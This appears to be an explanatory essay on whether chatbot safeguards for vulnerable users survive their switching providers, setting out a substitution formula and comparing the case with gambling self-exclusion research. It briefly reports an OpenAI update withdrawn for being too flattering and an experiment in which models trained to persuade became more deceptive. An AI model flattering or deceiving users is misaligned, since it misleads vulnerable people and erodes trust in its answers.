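# Protecting vulnerable users who move between competing AI providers

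## Vulnerable users, safeguards and the ways people change provider

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write, search and answer questions. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer emotional support or play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, and 14% of adults use them for company or emotional support. Journalists and researchers have linked some chatbot use, especially prolonged use, to delusions, dependence and suicide. Providers, the companies that offer chatbots to the public, have responded by changing how their chatbots answer and by barring some users, who can open an account with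 a competitor within minutes.

Li Linlin, a 24-year-old in China, lost her AI boyfriend in the summer of 2026. According to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, she had exchanged about 700,000 words with the chatbot over two years and cried for days after losing it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had closed their companion services to comply with new rules against chatbots that manipulate users' feelings. ByteDance directed its companion users to another of its apps, which offers personalised characters and stories, but Li said it was not the same. Other users tried to upload their old chat histories to different apps, hoping to bring their partners back.

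If those users succeeded, it is unclear what the closure protected them from. The same doubt applies whenever a provider restricts users for their own good. Does moving to another service undo the protection, and could competing providers do something together that none of them can do alone?

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is a person at higher risk of harm from a chatbot because of age, acute crisis, delusion, dependence or another condition, whether lasting or temporary. Because the condition may be temporary, a safeguard must start in time and should not continue long after the reason for it has ended.

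Childhood has the clearest end date of these conditions, because it ends on a known birthday that a document can prove. How much risk it brings is less certain. JCOTS judges that minors may be more susceptible to emotional harm because of their developmental needs, but it describes the scientific evidence on minors and chatbots as limited and finds documented harm among adults too. Many teenagers use companion chatbots as a toy. *What teens are doing with those role-playing chatbots* (2026), a New York Times feature reprinted in The Star, describes Quentin, a 15-year-old in Pennsylvania who thought his own use was mostly healthy and worried about other teenagers who were "completely addicted".

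An acute crisis, such as a period of suicidal thinking, can build and pass within hours or days, and can return. A safeguard that takes a week to set up may miss it. Delusions are false beliefs held against all evidence. They are common in psychosis, which alters thinking, belief and perception, and can also accompany mania, in which people have grandiose ideas and much energy on little sleep. An episode of psychosis or mania may end with treatment or may recur for years. People in the middle of one often do not think they are ill, so a safeguard they must request will reach few of them.

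Dependence on a companion can also fade. Quentin's friend Langdon once talked to chatbots for 14 hours straight and stopped only because his tablet broke. When he got another one months later, most of the urge to use them had gone, and he eventually gave chatbots up. One teenager's recollection is weak evidence, but the broken tablet did cut Langdon off from every chatbot on it at once, which no single provider can do.

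JCOTS found no meaningful policy distinction between services sold as companions and general-purpose chatbots that people use for company, since both rest on the same technology and can share the same design features. A person who moves from a companion app to a general-purpose chatbot may therefore still be at risk.

### How many people show signs of distress

The best-known figures come from one company. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how often three kinds of warning sign appeared in ChatGPT conversations:

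| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (this figure also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the psychosis and suicide percentages into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, and the same calculation gives 1.2 million for attachment. The three figures can't be added together because some users show more than one sign.

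OpenAI called these initial estimates and warned that they might change materially. They are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and rare conditions are hard to count this way. If 0.07% of 800 million users really were in a psychotic or manic emergency, a detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would raise about 560,000 correct flags and 800,000 mistaken ones. A mistaken flag would do a healthy user little harm if it led to a gentler answer, but much more if it locked their account.

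The estimates cover a single week, so they may also understate how many people are affected over a year. Where a state passes quickly, different people will be in it the next week, and the yearly number must be larger than the weekly one. The percentages alone are not enough to work out how much larger.

### What providers do now

A safeguard is any measure that a provider takes to lower the risk of harm to its users. Some safeguards keep the service available and make it safer, mostly by changing its answers. Others, called restrictions, withhold the service or one of its features from a user. It also matters whether the user chooses a safeguard or the provider imposes it.

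Crisis responses are safer answers that the provider applies to every user. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and to show local helplines, and ChatGPT may also suggest a break after long use. When OpenAI updated its default model in October 2025, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than with an older model, GPT-4o, depending on the subject. On more than 1,000 suicide and self-harm conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the share of answers that met its standard rose from 77% to 91%. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. JCOTS criticizes the general lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots.

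Age prediction software infers a user's age from behaviour. It determines which users face a restriction, but does not protect anyone by itself. Character.AI relied on it after it barred under-18s from talking to its characters on 25 November 2025, according to the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*. Quentin and his friends, who by then used the service only occasionally, still got in. The company's head of safety engineering told the New York Times that the prediction model focuses on active accounts. This priority is defensible because heavy users probably face more risk, but the model can miss under-18s who spread their time over several apps.

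OpenAI took a different route with the same age group, keeping teenagers on its service but changing what they encounter there. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chat, according to a report from the Canadian broadcaster CTV relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). But the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the product and found that it failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

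Parental controls give the choice to parents rather than to the user or the provider. Parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can receive an alert when the teenager shows signs of acute distress, but the teenager can still use the service. Other controls restrict access. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would let parents block their children from chatting with AI characters on its apps, with a US launch planned for early 2026.

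Adults can arrange something similar for themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May, that lets a user nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short message without a chat transcript. Users can remove the contact at any time, which respects their autonomy but also lets someone in crisis switch off the protection just as it is about to work.

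An account ban is the most straightforward restriction a provider can impose. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person later suspected of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The danger in that case was mainly to other people, but a provider that bans a user for the user's own protection has the same difficulty enforcing the ban.

None of these measures is a restriction that users place on themselves and cannot lift on impulse.

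### Four ways to move

Switching means leaving one service for another. When Character.AI barred minors, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, where small developers advertised to them, as The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) recounts. Switching takes some effort because the user has to find a new service, sign up and often rebuild a character or a shared history, which is why some of the Chinese users tried to carry their chats across.

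In economics, multi-homing means using several competing services at the same time. Quentin began with an app called Talkie after seeing its advertisements on YouTube, went on to Character.AI, and visited another platform when he wanted more sexually explicit characters. If one provider restricts its service, someone like Quentin can easily spend a few more hours on the accounts he already has elsewhere. This creates no new registration, so a researcher who looks for displaced users by counting sign-ups at other providers would miss him.

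A restricted person can also open a new account with the same provider. The Tumbler Ridge suspect did so after the June ban, according to a University of Technology Sydney essay on the lawsuits over such cases (UTS, 2026). The provider failed to recognise someone it had already banned. A provider can work on this problem without its competitors, though recognising people more reliably usually means collecting more information about everybody.

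Other people leave for reasons unrelated to safeguards and lose their protections when they do. If someone switches from ChatGPT to a cheaper or better chatbot, their trusted contact doesn't carry over, because the nomination is a setting in the ChatGPT account. A parent's alerts stop in the same way. A provider's insolvency can also force a change. Character.AI is in bankruptcy, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, names a buyer for its platform. If the court approves the sale, existing adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the buyer will run their safeguards. It has promised to maintain the present standards. Under-18 accounts will not transfer, so teenagers will lose what remains of theirs.

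These moves can look alike to the provider because the account becomes inactive in each case. Only moves that a restriction causes count against it. A teenager who would have tried another app anyway is not evidence that the age limit failed. A user who leaves over the price may still need the same protections at the new service.

### Gambling self-exclusion as a comparison

Gambling has long had a kind of safeguard that is missing from the list of chatbot measures above. In self-exclusion, a person asks a casino, betting shop or gambling website to refuse their custom for a set period, and cannot withdraw the request at will. Some exclusions bind a single venue or company. Others bind many or all licensed operators through one registration, because the operators all check the same central register. The comparison with AI is useful because the central difficulty in both is that a person's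 self-control comes and goes while a competitor is within easy reach. Researchers have also had years to follow excluded gamblers and ask whether they gambled anyway, and where. The comparison is imperfect because gambling operators hold licences and often have to identify their customers, whereas many chatbots ask for no proof of identity. Chatbots also have everyday uses, such as homework, that casinos do not. Self-excluded gamblers asked for the barrier, but a 16-year-old whom Character.AI locked out did not, and may have been much more determined to get round it.

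## The substitution argument and its arithmetic

Substitution means moving to a service that a safeguard does not cover, as when a gambler whom one casino turns away visits another. The argument that it defeats a provider acting alone has five steps:

1. Restricted users can reach another service cheaply.
2. Many of them do.
3. The other service is at least as harmful.
4. One provider's safeguard therefore protects hardly anyone.
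5. Providers must therefore act together.

The clearest AI version of the substitution argument comes from *Government Has a Choice* (Geist, 2026), an essay against a proposed Canadian ban on chatbots for children. Geist argues that a teenager who cannot use ChatGPT or Claude will probably turn to offshore services with no safety teams or to models that run on a laptop. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. The ban would close all the large commercial chatbots to children at once, and Geist recommends rules on how chatbots behave instead.

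Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, propose safeguards such as time limits, daily caps and chatbots that forget past conversations. They concede that these are partial solutions because users may "turn to unregulated providers", and they want binding rules for every chatbot maker. Like Geist, they rely on the law and do not ask competing companies to organise a joint restriction.

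Even if many users move to services that are just as harmful, one provider's safeguard may still protect a lot of people. If half of the restricted users move, the other half are better off. The safeguard fails almost completely only if nearly everyone moves or the new services are considerably worse than the old one.

The case for joint action by providers has to be that it prevents more harm than the alternatives, which could be true even where a single provider's safeguard works fairly well. One provider's failure would not show that joint action is necessary. A provider could keep its vulnerable users and give them safer answers, a legislature could set rules for all providers without any agreement among them, and parents could block apps on a child's phone. An agreement among the large companies would also do nothing about a model already on someone's laptop.

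### How much harm a restriction prevents

The answer depends mainly on two quantities. The substitution rate, s, is the share of restricted users who move to another service because of the restriction. The relative risk, r, is the harm per user at the new service divided by the harm per user at the old one before the restriction.

Suppose that 100 users each suffered one unit of harm before a provider restricted them. If 50 of them move to a service that is half as harmful, they suffer 25 units there. If the other 50 suffer no further harm of this kind, the restriction has prevented 75 of the original 100 units. In general:

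Share of harm prevented = 1 − s·r

When s·r equals 1, the restriction is useless, because the people who move suffer as much harm in total as the whole group did before. When s·r is above 1, the restriction does more harm than good. To cancel the benefit, the new service has to be twice as harmful as the old one if half of the users move, and five times as harmful if a fifth move.

Relative risk can be above or below 1. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found far more sustained harm from companion apps than from the safest general-purpose chatbots in test conversations about a crisis. Someone who leaves a companion app for one of those chatbots may therefore end up safer.

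A restriction can also shrink a group while making those who remain more hostile. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for self-described involuntary celibates. Both communities moved to their own websites after Reddit stopped most members from posting in the Trump forum and banned the other. The Trump community fell from about 80,000 users in the 120 days before the restriction to about 38,500 on the new site in the 120 days after. The other community fell from about 18,000 to 2,300. Some users of the new sites were newcomers, so the later figures probably overstate how many people moved. The Trump community became more hostile after the move, while the other showed mostly insignificant changes. Hostile posts mainly hurt other people, so these results are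 weak evidence about the harm a lonely or suicidal chatbot user would suffer.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the people who moved had been more active than average on Reddit. A similar pattern among chatbot users would raise r. If the people who move are already the worst affected, harm per user will be higher at the new service even when the two services are equally dangerous. Suppose 10 out of 100 users suffer half of all the harm, and only those 10 move, to an identical service. Then s is 0.1 but r is 5, and half of the harm remains. A provider that saw only 10% of the users move might wrongly conclude that it had prevented 90% of the harm.

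The formula assumes that everyone who does not move stays away. But some people get back into the restricted service, so the old harm continues. This is called circumvention. Geist reports that in three months of data on Australia's social media ban for under-16s, roughly 70% of previously active users that age still had access to at least one regulated platform. Gambling researchers often count any gambling during an exclusion period as a breach. A breach rate can therefore mix circumvention with substitution, so it does not give s directly.

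A restriction can also do harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) that a ban would cut young people off from round-the-clock support. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) wants makers to prove companion chatbots safe before children can use them again. But she also cites a study of students who used Replika, in which 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Losing the app might be dangerous for those students.

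Let c be the average harm that the restriction itself causes each restricted user, as a fraction of the original harm. The share of harm prevented is then 1 − s·r − c. This added harm probably falls most heavily on users who don't move to another chatbot, because those who do may recover some of the support they lost. A measure that lowers s may therefore raise c.

### When wider coverage does worse

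In the following invented example, when one provider acts alone, half of its restricted users move to services that are on average as harmful as its own. When many providers act together, the same users have fewer alternatives, and only a fifth of them move.

| Who restricts | s | r | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider alone | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Many providers, where the remaining services are twice as harmful | 0.2 | 2 | 60% |
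| Many providers, where the remaining services are three times as harmful | 0.2 | 3 | 40% |

Joint action divides the number of people who move by 2.5, so it does better than acting alone only if it multiplies the relative risk by less than 2.5.

The 40% result could come about as follows. When the provider acts alone, 40 of its 100 users go to large competitors that are half as harmful, and 10 go to fringe services that are three times as harmful. The two groups suffer 20 and 30 units of harm, or 50 in total. If the large competitors also restrict these users, 30 of the 40 who would have gone to them give up chatbots and 10 go to the fringe services. The 30 avoid 15 units of harm, but the 10 suffer 30 units instead of 5. Total harm rises from 50 units to 60, so with these numbers the large competitors' restrictions do more harm than good.

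Geist's worry about offshore services fits this pattern. A law that covered every large provider might leave few teenagers using chatbots but put those few at much greater risk.

Lost support narrows the advantage of joint action even when the remaining services are only twice as harmful. If each user who stays away loses support worth 0.1 units, the share of harm prevented falls from 50% to 45% for the single provider and from 60% to 52% for the group. The example also counts only one provider's users, but joint action would restrict other providers' vulnerable users too, and a full calculation would include the effects on them.

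### Delay

A restriction may help even someone who eventually moves to another provider, if the danger passes first. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, a 2011 article, explains that suicidal crises are usually short, so a barrier may hold a person back until the risk has passed. If the person does find a substitute, it may be less deadly, which would make r less than 1.

*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of places where suicides had been frequent. Where the authorities restricted access, deaths at those places fell by about 91%. Deaths at nearby places of the same type hardly changed. At places of other or unspecified types, the estimate was a 19% rise, with a plausible range from a 10% fall to a 58% rise.

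Suicides overall showed no clear change. The estimate was a 3% fall, with a range from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. The restrictions may still have saved lives. In Australia, for example, such places account for only about 1% of suicides, and a reduction of that size would be hard to detect in the total.

Earlier findings were less reassuring. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 reviews, one of which had found that deaths fell 86% at restricted sites but rose 44% at nearby ones. These percentages start from different numbers of deaths, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net change. Too and colleagues note that the earlier review still found an overall fall in deaths of the same kind. Steeg and colleagues rated the quality of 12 of the 20 reviews critically low.

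A chatbot restriction probably causes less delay, because opening another account takes minutes and a crisis can last for hours. Delay also does little against a dependence or delusion that persists for months. But switching might make the user safer at first, because the new chatbot will usually start without the old conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). That advantage may disappear if the user brings the old chat history along.

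### People who already use several services

Someone who already uses two chatbots does not need to move when one of them closes. Estimates of how common this multi-homing is vary widely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two AI assistants in the previous six months. Apptopia (2026), an app-analytics company, found that 86% of American chatbot-app users actually used only one app in the second quarter of 2026, while 11% used two and 3% used three or more.

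The definitions and samples explain much of the difference. Apptopia counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly from technology forums and professional networks, where people are more likely to try several products. Neither studied vulnerable users separately.

Multi-homing can make a restriction look less effective than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 restricted users are using another chatbot a month later, but 40 of those 60 were already using it and use it no more than before. The restriction caused only 20 people to move, so s is 0.2, not 0.6. The 40 may still suffer harm from the other chatbot, but they would have suffered it anyway, and the restriction has removed the harm from the first one.

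If they fill the empty hours with the other app, however, the harm from those extra hours counts against the restriction.

### Benefits that spread

Decades of evaluations, mostly of policing and physical security in small areas, suggest that preventing crime in one place moves it elsewhere in only a minority of cases, contrary to a long-standing objection. About as often, nearby areas without a prevention scheme become safer, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders may overestimate how far a scheme reaches, or decide that finding another target is not worth the effort.

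These results show that substitution needs to be measured even when it seems obvious, but they do not give a value of s for chatbots. Offenders tend to avoid unfamiliar places, and most of the evaluations covered only areas close to the scheme, whereas all the chatbots on a phone are equally easy to reach.

One provider's restriction could benefit users elsewhere if competitors copied it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that after Character.AI announced its age limit in October 2025, a lawyer for families suing the company hoped others would follow. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, thought government inquiries and public outcry might lead more companies to do so. Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project, objected that the limit "doesn't change any of the incentives"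 to design the products differently, since adults are susceptible to the same manipulation.

A restriction can also prevent people from starting. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that the two communities attracted fewer newcomers after leaving Reddit. The formula includes only people who were already users, so it would leave out a similar benefit to children who never start using a companion chatbot.

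### The argument from competitive pressure

A separate argument is that a careful company that loses users to laxer rivals may weaken its own safeguards to win them back. Bernstein makes this argument about companion chatbots and concludes that the law must set a minimum standard for every competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more broadly that firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to less cautious ones.

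People can easily confuse the substitution argument with the argument about competitive pressure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of invented scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which a safety manager must choose between strict and loose safeguards while a rival makes the same choice. If only the rival loosens its safeguards, risky customers move there, the danger to the world stays high and the strict company loses business. The danger persists because of substitution, while the lost business creates competitive pressure. Each company does better by loosening its safeguards, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that both stay strict, so the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma. It concerns malicious customers, and because it is invented, it isn't evidence of how real companies behave.

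Harm to users who switch services and commercial pressure on the company they leave can occur separately. If OpenAI barred the estimated 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and every one moved to a more harmful service, the restriction would do more harm than good. But the company would lose too few users to feel much commercial pressure. Making the chatbot less flattering for everyone might drive away many healthy customers even if few vulnerable people moved.

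OpenAI faced some of this pressure in 2025. In August it released GPT-5, a safer default model, and some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality.

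This is good evidence of pressure, but it does not show that the October changes made vulnerable users less safe. Users can also push a company towards safety. In April, OpenAI had released an update that made people in trials return more often, despite an internal team's concern that it was too flattering. Vocal users hated the flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days.

Two experiments suggest how competition can weaken safety. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more persuasive but more deceptive. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were losing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Neither experiment reproduced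 the lawsuits and damage to reputation that a real provider might face.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result with an economic model of companies that build products on another company's AI. It finds that competition among these companies generally leads to more investment in safety. They bear some of the costs when the underlying AI is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. The result assumes that the companies are alike, and it concerns competition among a provider's business customers, whereas Bernstein worries about rivals competing for the public.

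The disagreement is largely about who pays for the harm. If lawsuits or lost customers make providers pay, competition can reward safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm to a vulnerable chatbot user can be all of these, although OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. A common minimum standard could relieve the pressure on careful providers even if no vulnerable user ever moved, but it would not protect people who moved to services it did not cover.

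## Gambling self-exclusion at a single venue or operator

The first formal self-exclusion programme began in 1989 at a casino in Manitoba, Canada. Many of the programmes that followed covered a single casino or company, and gambling websites later introduced their own. An operator with such a programme is in much the same position as a chatbot provider acting alone.

### How single-operator exclusion works

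Nowatzki and Williams (2002), in *Casino Self-Exclusion Programmes*, describe the usual procedure at a casino. The gambler fills in an application, poses for a photograph and receives contact details for counselling. The agreement lasts from six months to a lifetime, and in most places the gambler cannot cancel it early. The casino stops sending promotions. It may also have to check its list of excluded people before it issues a loyalty card, cashes a cheque or pays out a large jackpot.

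Otherwise enforcement depends on security guards, who try to remember photographs of excluded people. When a guard recognises someone, the casino asks them to leave and usually keeps any winnings. In some places they may also face a fine or a trespassing charge. But guards cannot memorise thousands of faces, and some people change their appearance. In Missouri, casinos caught most violators only when they claimed a jackpot or tried to cash a cheque. Four guards at the Montreal casino, whose main job was to look for excluded gamblers, removed 800 or 900 a month in the late 1990s. They had removed many of them before, since Quebec had no penalty for returning.

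A gambling website can enforce self-exclusion by locking the player's account. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* (Luquiens, Dugravot and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works in France. Players choose a period of up to three years, during which they cannot play on the site and receive no offers from it. New customers must provide an identity card, which should stop an excluded player from opening another account under a false name. When the period ends, the company emails the player, who can start again at once. *International Prevalence of Self-exclusion From Gambling* (Bijker, Booth and colleagues, 2023) notes that self-excluding online is usually easier than at a casino because it requires no interview or photograph.

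### Getting back in and going elsewhere

Ladouceur and colleagues published the first study of gambling self-exclusion in 2000. They surveyed 220 people who had excluded themselves from a casino in Quebec, where each of the three casinos ran its own programme and gamblers could exclude themselves from one while keeping access to the other two. Nowatzki and Williams explain that the figures on returning to the casino and giving up gambling come from only 53 of these people, who had excluded themselves before and came back to do so again. Later summaries often apply the study's results to all 220.

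Of those 53, 36% had circumvented their previous exclusion by going back into the casino, a median of six times. The previous exclusions had typically lasted six to 12 months, so six visits is roughly one every month or two. Those who went back said it had been easy to get in without being recognised.

The study also found that 50% of excluded gamblers had played other games, such as video poker, that the exclusion did not cover. This figure is closer to a substitution rate but probably too high, because some of them must have played these games before the exclusion. Other games were easy to find. In 2000–01, gambling machines outside Quebec's casinos earned more than twice as much as the casinos did.

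Of the 53 people, 64% had stayed out of the casino but only 30% had stopped gambling completely, so about a third must have kept to the agreement while gambling elsewhere. A casino that counted only the people its guards caught would have recorded that third as successes.

These 53 people may not be typical, because those who recovered after one exclusion had no reason to sign again and those who found it useless may not have bothered. Other early evidence is even more limited. A follow-up at the Mohegan Sun casino in Connecticut reached 20 excluded gamblers, of whom four had returned, most of them more than nine times.

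Better enforcement can keep more excluded gamblers out of a venue without stopping them from gambling elsewhere. Holland Casino, which ran 12 casinos in the Netherlands, checked every visitor's identity against a computer record, and excluded people got back in much less often than in Canada. Yet nearly half of the problem gamblers in a Dutch study looked for alternatives while excluded, including illegal gambling, amusement arcades, online gambling and trips across the border.

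### What improved despite the breaches

In *Self-exclusion program* (2007), Ladouceur's group then followed people from the day they signed up. Security staff at Quebec casinos passed on the names of 239 people, and 161 agreed to telephone interviews every six months for two years. About 73% met the diagnostic criteria for pathological gambling, as psychiatrists then called gambling addiction.

Many people broke the agreement. At the six-month interview, about 40% of those with six-month or 12-month exclusions had been back to a casino, as had 22% of those with 24-month exclusions. At the one-year interview, 55% of those with 12-month exclusions had been back. The 24-month group began with only about 33 people, so its figures are especially uncertain.

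Even so, participants reported weaker urges to gamble and a stronger sense of control. Gambling interfered less with their work, mood and daily activities, and their scores on two standard measures of addiction fell. Nearly all of this improvement came in the first six months. The breach rate alone may understate how useful the programme was, because someone who returns to the casino a few times can still gamble much less than before.

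Breaches may still matter. The 2024 review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study in which symptoms fell after six months of self-exclusion, but less among the fifth of participants who had tried to get back in. Those people may already have had more severe problems, so the breaches may not explain the difference.

Some of the improvement in gambling problems can last after an exclusion ends. *Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers* (Turner, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studied people in Ontario who had asked to return to venues run by the province's government-owned gambling company. On a questionnaire where a score of eight or more indicates a severe problem, their average score was 10.5 before exclusion, 5.6 during it, and 7.1 a year after they regained access.

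Fewer than half of the 235 participants answered each follow-up survey. When applying to return, participants had to recall what their condition had been before exclusion. The sample also left out people who never applied to return, who may have done better.

### Exclusion from one gambling website

*The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,203 customers who excluded themselves from one British online casino between January 2021 and August 2022. It used account records, which, unlike interviews, don't depend on people's memory and honesty. Of the customers who chose up to 38 days, 75.3% gambled there again after the exclusion ended, compared with 0.9% (12 of 1,383) of those who chose at least 90 days.

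Longer exclusions may work better, but the size of this gap is misleading. People chose their own exclusion period, and those who chose a longer one had been betting less and on fewer days. They also had less time to return before the data ended, although everyone had at least 30 days. Because the records came from one company, they don't show whether a customer who never came back stopped gambling or moved to a competitor.

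Hopfgartner and colleagues also compared customers who had excluded themselves with customers who had not, matching them on age, sex, recent betting and the games they played. Those who returned after a short exclusion bet about as much as their matches, so a month away had apparently not changed their habits. The exclusion did keep them off that site for the month, though, and even a delay can help in a brief crisis.

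Luquiens and colleagues followed people for longer on a French poker website. They compared 4,887 players who excluded themselves for the first time with 4,451 players of similar age, sex and account history who had never done so:

| Average over four weeks | Self-excluders | Comparison players |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss before the exclusion | €398.50 | €12.90 |
| Net loss a year after it ended | €32.30 | €4.20 |
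| Hours played before the exclusion | 32.8 | 3.5 |
| Hours played a year after it ended | 6.3 | 1.3 |

Self-excluders' losses fell by 92%, but losses also fell by 67% among comparison players, who had not excluded themselves. The researchers could not match the two groups on how much they gambled, so the groups were very different at the start. The average exclusion lasted 614 days, so the final measurements came more than two and a half years after people signed up. Many players would have lost interest in the site by then anyway.

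A fairer comparison includes only heavy players. Among people who had lost more than €170 in four weeks, self-excluders did not cut their losses significantly more than the others, who had also cut down a great deal. With only 79 such players in the comparison group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Among those who had played for more than 23 hours, self-excluders did reduce their hours more, though the effect was small. Like the British study, this one had no data on what players did on other sites.

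### Why the improvement may have other causes

People who sign an exclusion agreement have usually already decided to change. Nowatzki and Williams suggest that, where enforcement is lax, people may succeed more because they made that decision and declared it publicly than because guards keep them out. An earlier study that Luquiens and colleagues cite found similar gambling outcomes after self-exclusion alone, counselling alone and the two together. This could be because the decision to get help accounted for much of the effect, or because self-exclusion and counselling are about equally effective.

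People also tend to self-exclude at a particularly bad time. In the 2007 Quebec study, 91% said a specific event had prompted them, and three-quarters gave money problems as their main reason. If someone's gambling rises and falls over the years, the months after an unusually bad period will probably be better whatever they do. This effect, called regression to the mean, may explain part of the early improvement in Quebec and part of the decline among heavy French poker players who did not exclude themselves.

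Many participants also drop out of the studies. Of the 161 people who started the Quebec study, 117 gave interviews after six months, but only 53 did after two years. If people who had relapsed were less willing to be interviewed, those who remained would look healthier than the full group. Even if all 53 had recovered, they would have been only a third of those who started.

In the Ontario results, participants bought fewer lottery tickets during the exclusion and were still buying fewer a year after it ended, although it never covered tickets sold in shops. Being barred from the casino cannot directly explain this, so their own resolve or a natural recovery probably contributed. They also did not bet significantly more on horses, bingo or sport a year after returning than before the exclusion, as they might have if they had switched to other forms of gambling.

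A comparison group would help separate these explanations, but few studies have one. *A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* (2018) found 19 eligible studies of exclusion from physical venues, and in all of them researchers observed existing programmes instead of assigning people to one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Self Exclusion Programs in Reducing Gambling Harm*, a more recent American study, surveyed 832 people who had excluded themselves at least once, but did not follow them over time.

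Assigning exclusion at random is the best way to isolate its effect. Caillon and colleagues did this in France, in *Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion from Internet Gambling Sites* (2019). They asked 30 online gamblers to exclude themselves from their favourite websites for seven days and let another 30 gamble as usual. The two groups did not differ significantly in money wagered or time spent gambling after 15 days or after two months.

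At two months, the excluded group felt more able to stop and had fewer illusions about controlling the result of a game. These differences were only just statistically significant, and the study tested so many outcomes that one or two could have appeared by chance. None of the excluded gamblers reported using other gambling websites during the week.

This trial provides little evidence about people who seek exclusion in desperation. It left out gamblers with the most severe problems and anyone in debt or in treatment, and more than half of the participants had never felt that they had a gambling problem. Its seven-day exclusion was also much shorter than a typical casino exclusion. No randomised trial has tested a long exclusion among people who want one, perhaps because doing so would mean turning some of them away.

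*Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* (2021), which compares earlier reviews, concludes that the evidence does not yet firmly establish how effective self-exclusion is. The reviews differ on how much gambling behaviour changes, but all find that people who exclude themselves generally benefit. It is therefore fairly well established that people do better after signing up, but exclusion itself may account for anywhere from a small to a substantial part of the improvement.

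### What a lone operator can offer

An exclusion can help someone who wants to stop even if it is imperfectly enforced. Of the people in the 2007 study who stayed out of the casino, 45% said they had decided to respect their commitment. About a third of participants said they would feel shame, guilt or humiliation if someone caught them going back. A chatbot provider could offer the same kind of commitment without waiting for its competitors, although a user trying to get back into a locked account would not face the embarrassment of being stopped by a guard. The evidence applies much less to restrictions that a provider imposes, such as Character.AI's age limit.

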